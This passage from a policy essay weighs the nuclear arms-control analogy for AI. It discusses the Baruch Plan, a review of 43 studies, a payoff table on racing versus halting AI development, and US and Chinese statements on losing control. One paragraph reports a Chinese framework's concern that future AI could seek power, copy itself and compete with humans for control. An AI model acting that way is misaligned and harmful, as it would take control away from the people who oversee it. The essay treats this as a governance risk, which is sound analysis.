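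The paper concludes that the United States should act alone, denying China chips, software and talent while moving as fast as it can. It cites estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs could last five to ten years. According to a disclosure in the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the category-error argument, from ideas that arose in a conversation with it, though this has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

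The objection that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is a category error is a good argument against a treaty that tried to count AI weapons. It is much weaker against the plans that most resemble Baruch's, which would count chips and limit training. Atomic energy was not a countable weapon in 1946 either, so the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants proposed to control the ore and the plants. Treaties that counted and capped missiles came a quarter of a century later, in 1972. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt comparisons with those treaties, but it does little to weaken the comparison with the Baruch Plan.

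Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on controlling inputs, with strict controls on cloud access and even on "the chips already in the wild". If the United States could track those chips against China's wishes, inspectors should be able to track them at least as well with China's consent. In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker compared AI verification with nuclear verification and thought the difficulties could be manageable if governments focused on chips and prepared verification methods in advance.

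Their more serious objection is about cheating. They expect courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. This is the inspection dispute again, and better monitoring would partly answer it. But monitoring is not enough if nobody is willing to punish violations. They cite the Treaty of Versailles, under which other governments knew that Germany was violating its arms limits and did nothing.

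### Hatz's defence of the analogy

Hatz agrees that the differences are large but thinks critics expect too much from the comparison. She reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that many did not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help describe how AI differs from nuclear technology as well as how it is similar. Others use the history as a warning, or to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international ownership of atomic plants.

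The warnings are the most useful for judging AI control plans, because even the differences between atomic energy and AI can be instructive. If AI has no plateau, for instance, negotiators should not count on the kind of parity that made a freeze acceptable in 1972. The third use is riskier because, although the Baruch Plan shows that officials can propose something radical, the Soviet Union refused it.

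The review is weaker evidence than one might expect from its size. Hatz included only studies that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining that case closely. Scholars who thought the comparison useless would rarely have written a study that qualified. She also searched only for work in English, so the review offers little evidence of how Chinese scholars see the comparison. The review does establish that pointing out differences is not enough to dismiss the analogy. A critic has to show that a particular lesson depends on a similarity that does not exist.

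### If both sides feared that the winner would also lose

An atomic bomb endangered the country that built it only if another country could strike back, and in 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons. An uncontrolled superintelligence might destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. If leaders believed this, they could gain by stopping development, as no leader could in 1946.

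An example with invented points shows how much difference the belief could make. Suppose a deal to stop is worth 20 points to each country. Winning a race safely is worth 60, losing it is worth −40, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each country. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Believed chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Race while the other stops (stopping too is worth 20) | Stop while the other races | Race while the other races |
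|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | −46 | −1 |
| 25% | 20 | −55 | −17.5 |
| 50% | −20 | −70 | −45 |
| 90% | −84 | −94 | −89 |

If both countries put the chance of disaster below 25 per cent, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 25 per cent, each would rather stop if the other stops, but would still race if the other races. A country that stops alone faces nearly the same danger and also loses the race. Shared fear makes a deal easier to keep, but the two governments still have to reach one.

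The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 75 per cent, joining the race would be worth −72.5 points, slightly worse than the −70 for staying out. A country that thought its own work added that much risk would stop even without a treaty.

The dispute over inspection would weaken the most of the three. In the earlier example of the trade-off between transparency and security, inspectors needed a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, but could have at most a 50 per cent chance without compromising security. If fear of catastrophe cut the gain from undetected cheating from 60 points to 20, a chance of about 33 per cent would be enough, and a deal would become possible. Some inspection would still be necessary, because neither government could be sure that the other shared this fear. A company or a faction in the army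 might also think its own system was safe and carry on in secret.

The staging problem would ease only for a time. During a halt, a lead in the race to superintelligence would be worth little if winning meant disaster. The United States would still profit from its lead in ordinary products, hacking and weapons, so it would want something in return for giving that up. The temptation to race would also return at the end of the halt, as it would under the MIRI draft. If a country lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 50 per cent to 5, the value of racing in secret would rise from −20 points to 52. Hatz describes a model of AI races in which Stafford and colleagues found a similar paradox. Investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging faster deployment.

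The dispute over who decides would remain, and might get worse. Two governments can agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone and still disagree about whether a particular project is close to creating one. A government that believed the project was close would have a strong reason to attack without waiting for a vote. The United States tolerated a Soviet bomb from 1949 on, but a government that expected a rival's AI to destroy it would be less patient, even if that expectation was wrong.

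Fear also does not lead everyone to favour restraint. Dodge and Hochberg write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", yet in the same paper they urge the United States to move as quickly as possible.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about losing control

Chinese official documents have been more explicit about this danger. A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 said it could not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to human survival. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and repeated the point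 at the White House on 24 September.

Other Chinese statements suggest much less fear. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Chen also warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Such a fear of American AI would give the Chinese government a reason to catch up rather than stop.

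President Trump has mostly resisted limits on AI. On the day of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global regulation that could control AI. The next day, however, he spoke of joint guardrails with China.

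His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has gone further. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech in which he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Exchanging these methods may be harder than it sounds. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing safety methods for complex technologies takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

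Bessent also said after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is about who makes decisions in war, and it would not stop a company from building a system that nobody could control.

The American and Chinese governments announced in September that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which is the most relevant step so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "SI". Such a channel is useful only if an incident in one country could harm or alarm the other, so both governments seem to accept that they share some of the danger. But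 they can accept this without believing that a race would destroy the winner.

None of these statements is strong evidence of what the leaders believe. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours limits because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. If so, Chinese leaders would talk about losing control of AI whether or not they feared it. Trump has the opposite incentive, since admitting the danger would make it harder to justify racing ahead. A government would be more convincing if it made a sacrifice, such as holding back its own companies. Neither government has promised one in these statements, and both still behave as if they put the chance of catastrophe nearer to 10 per cent than to 50.
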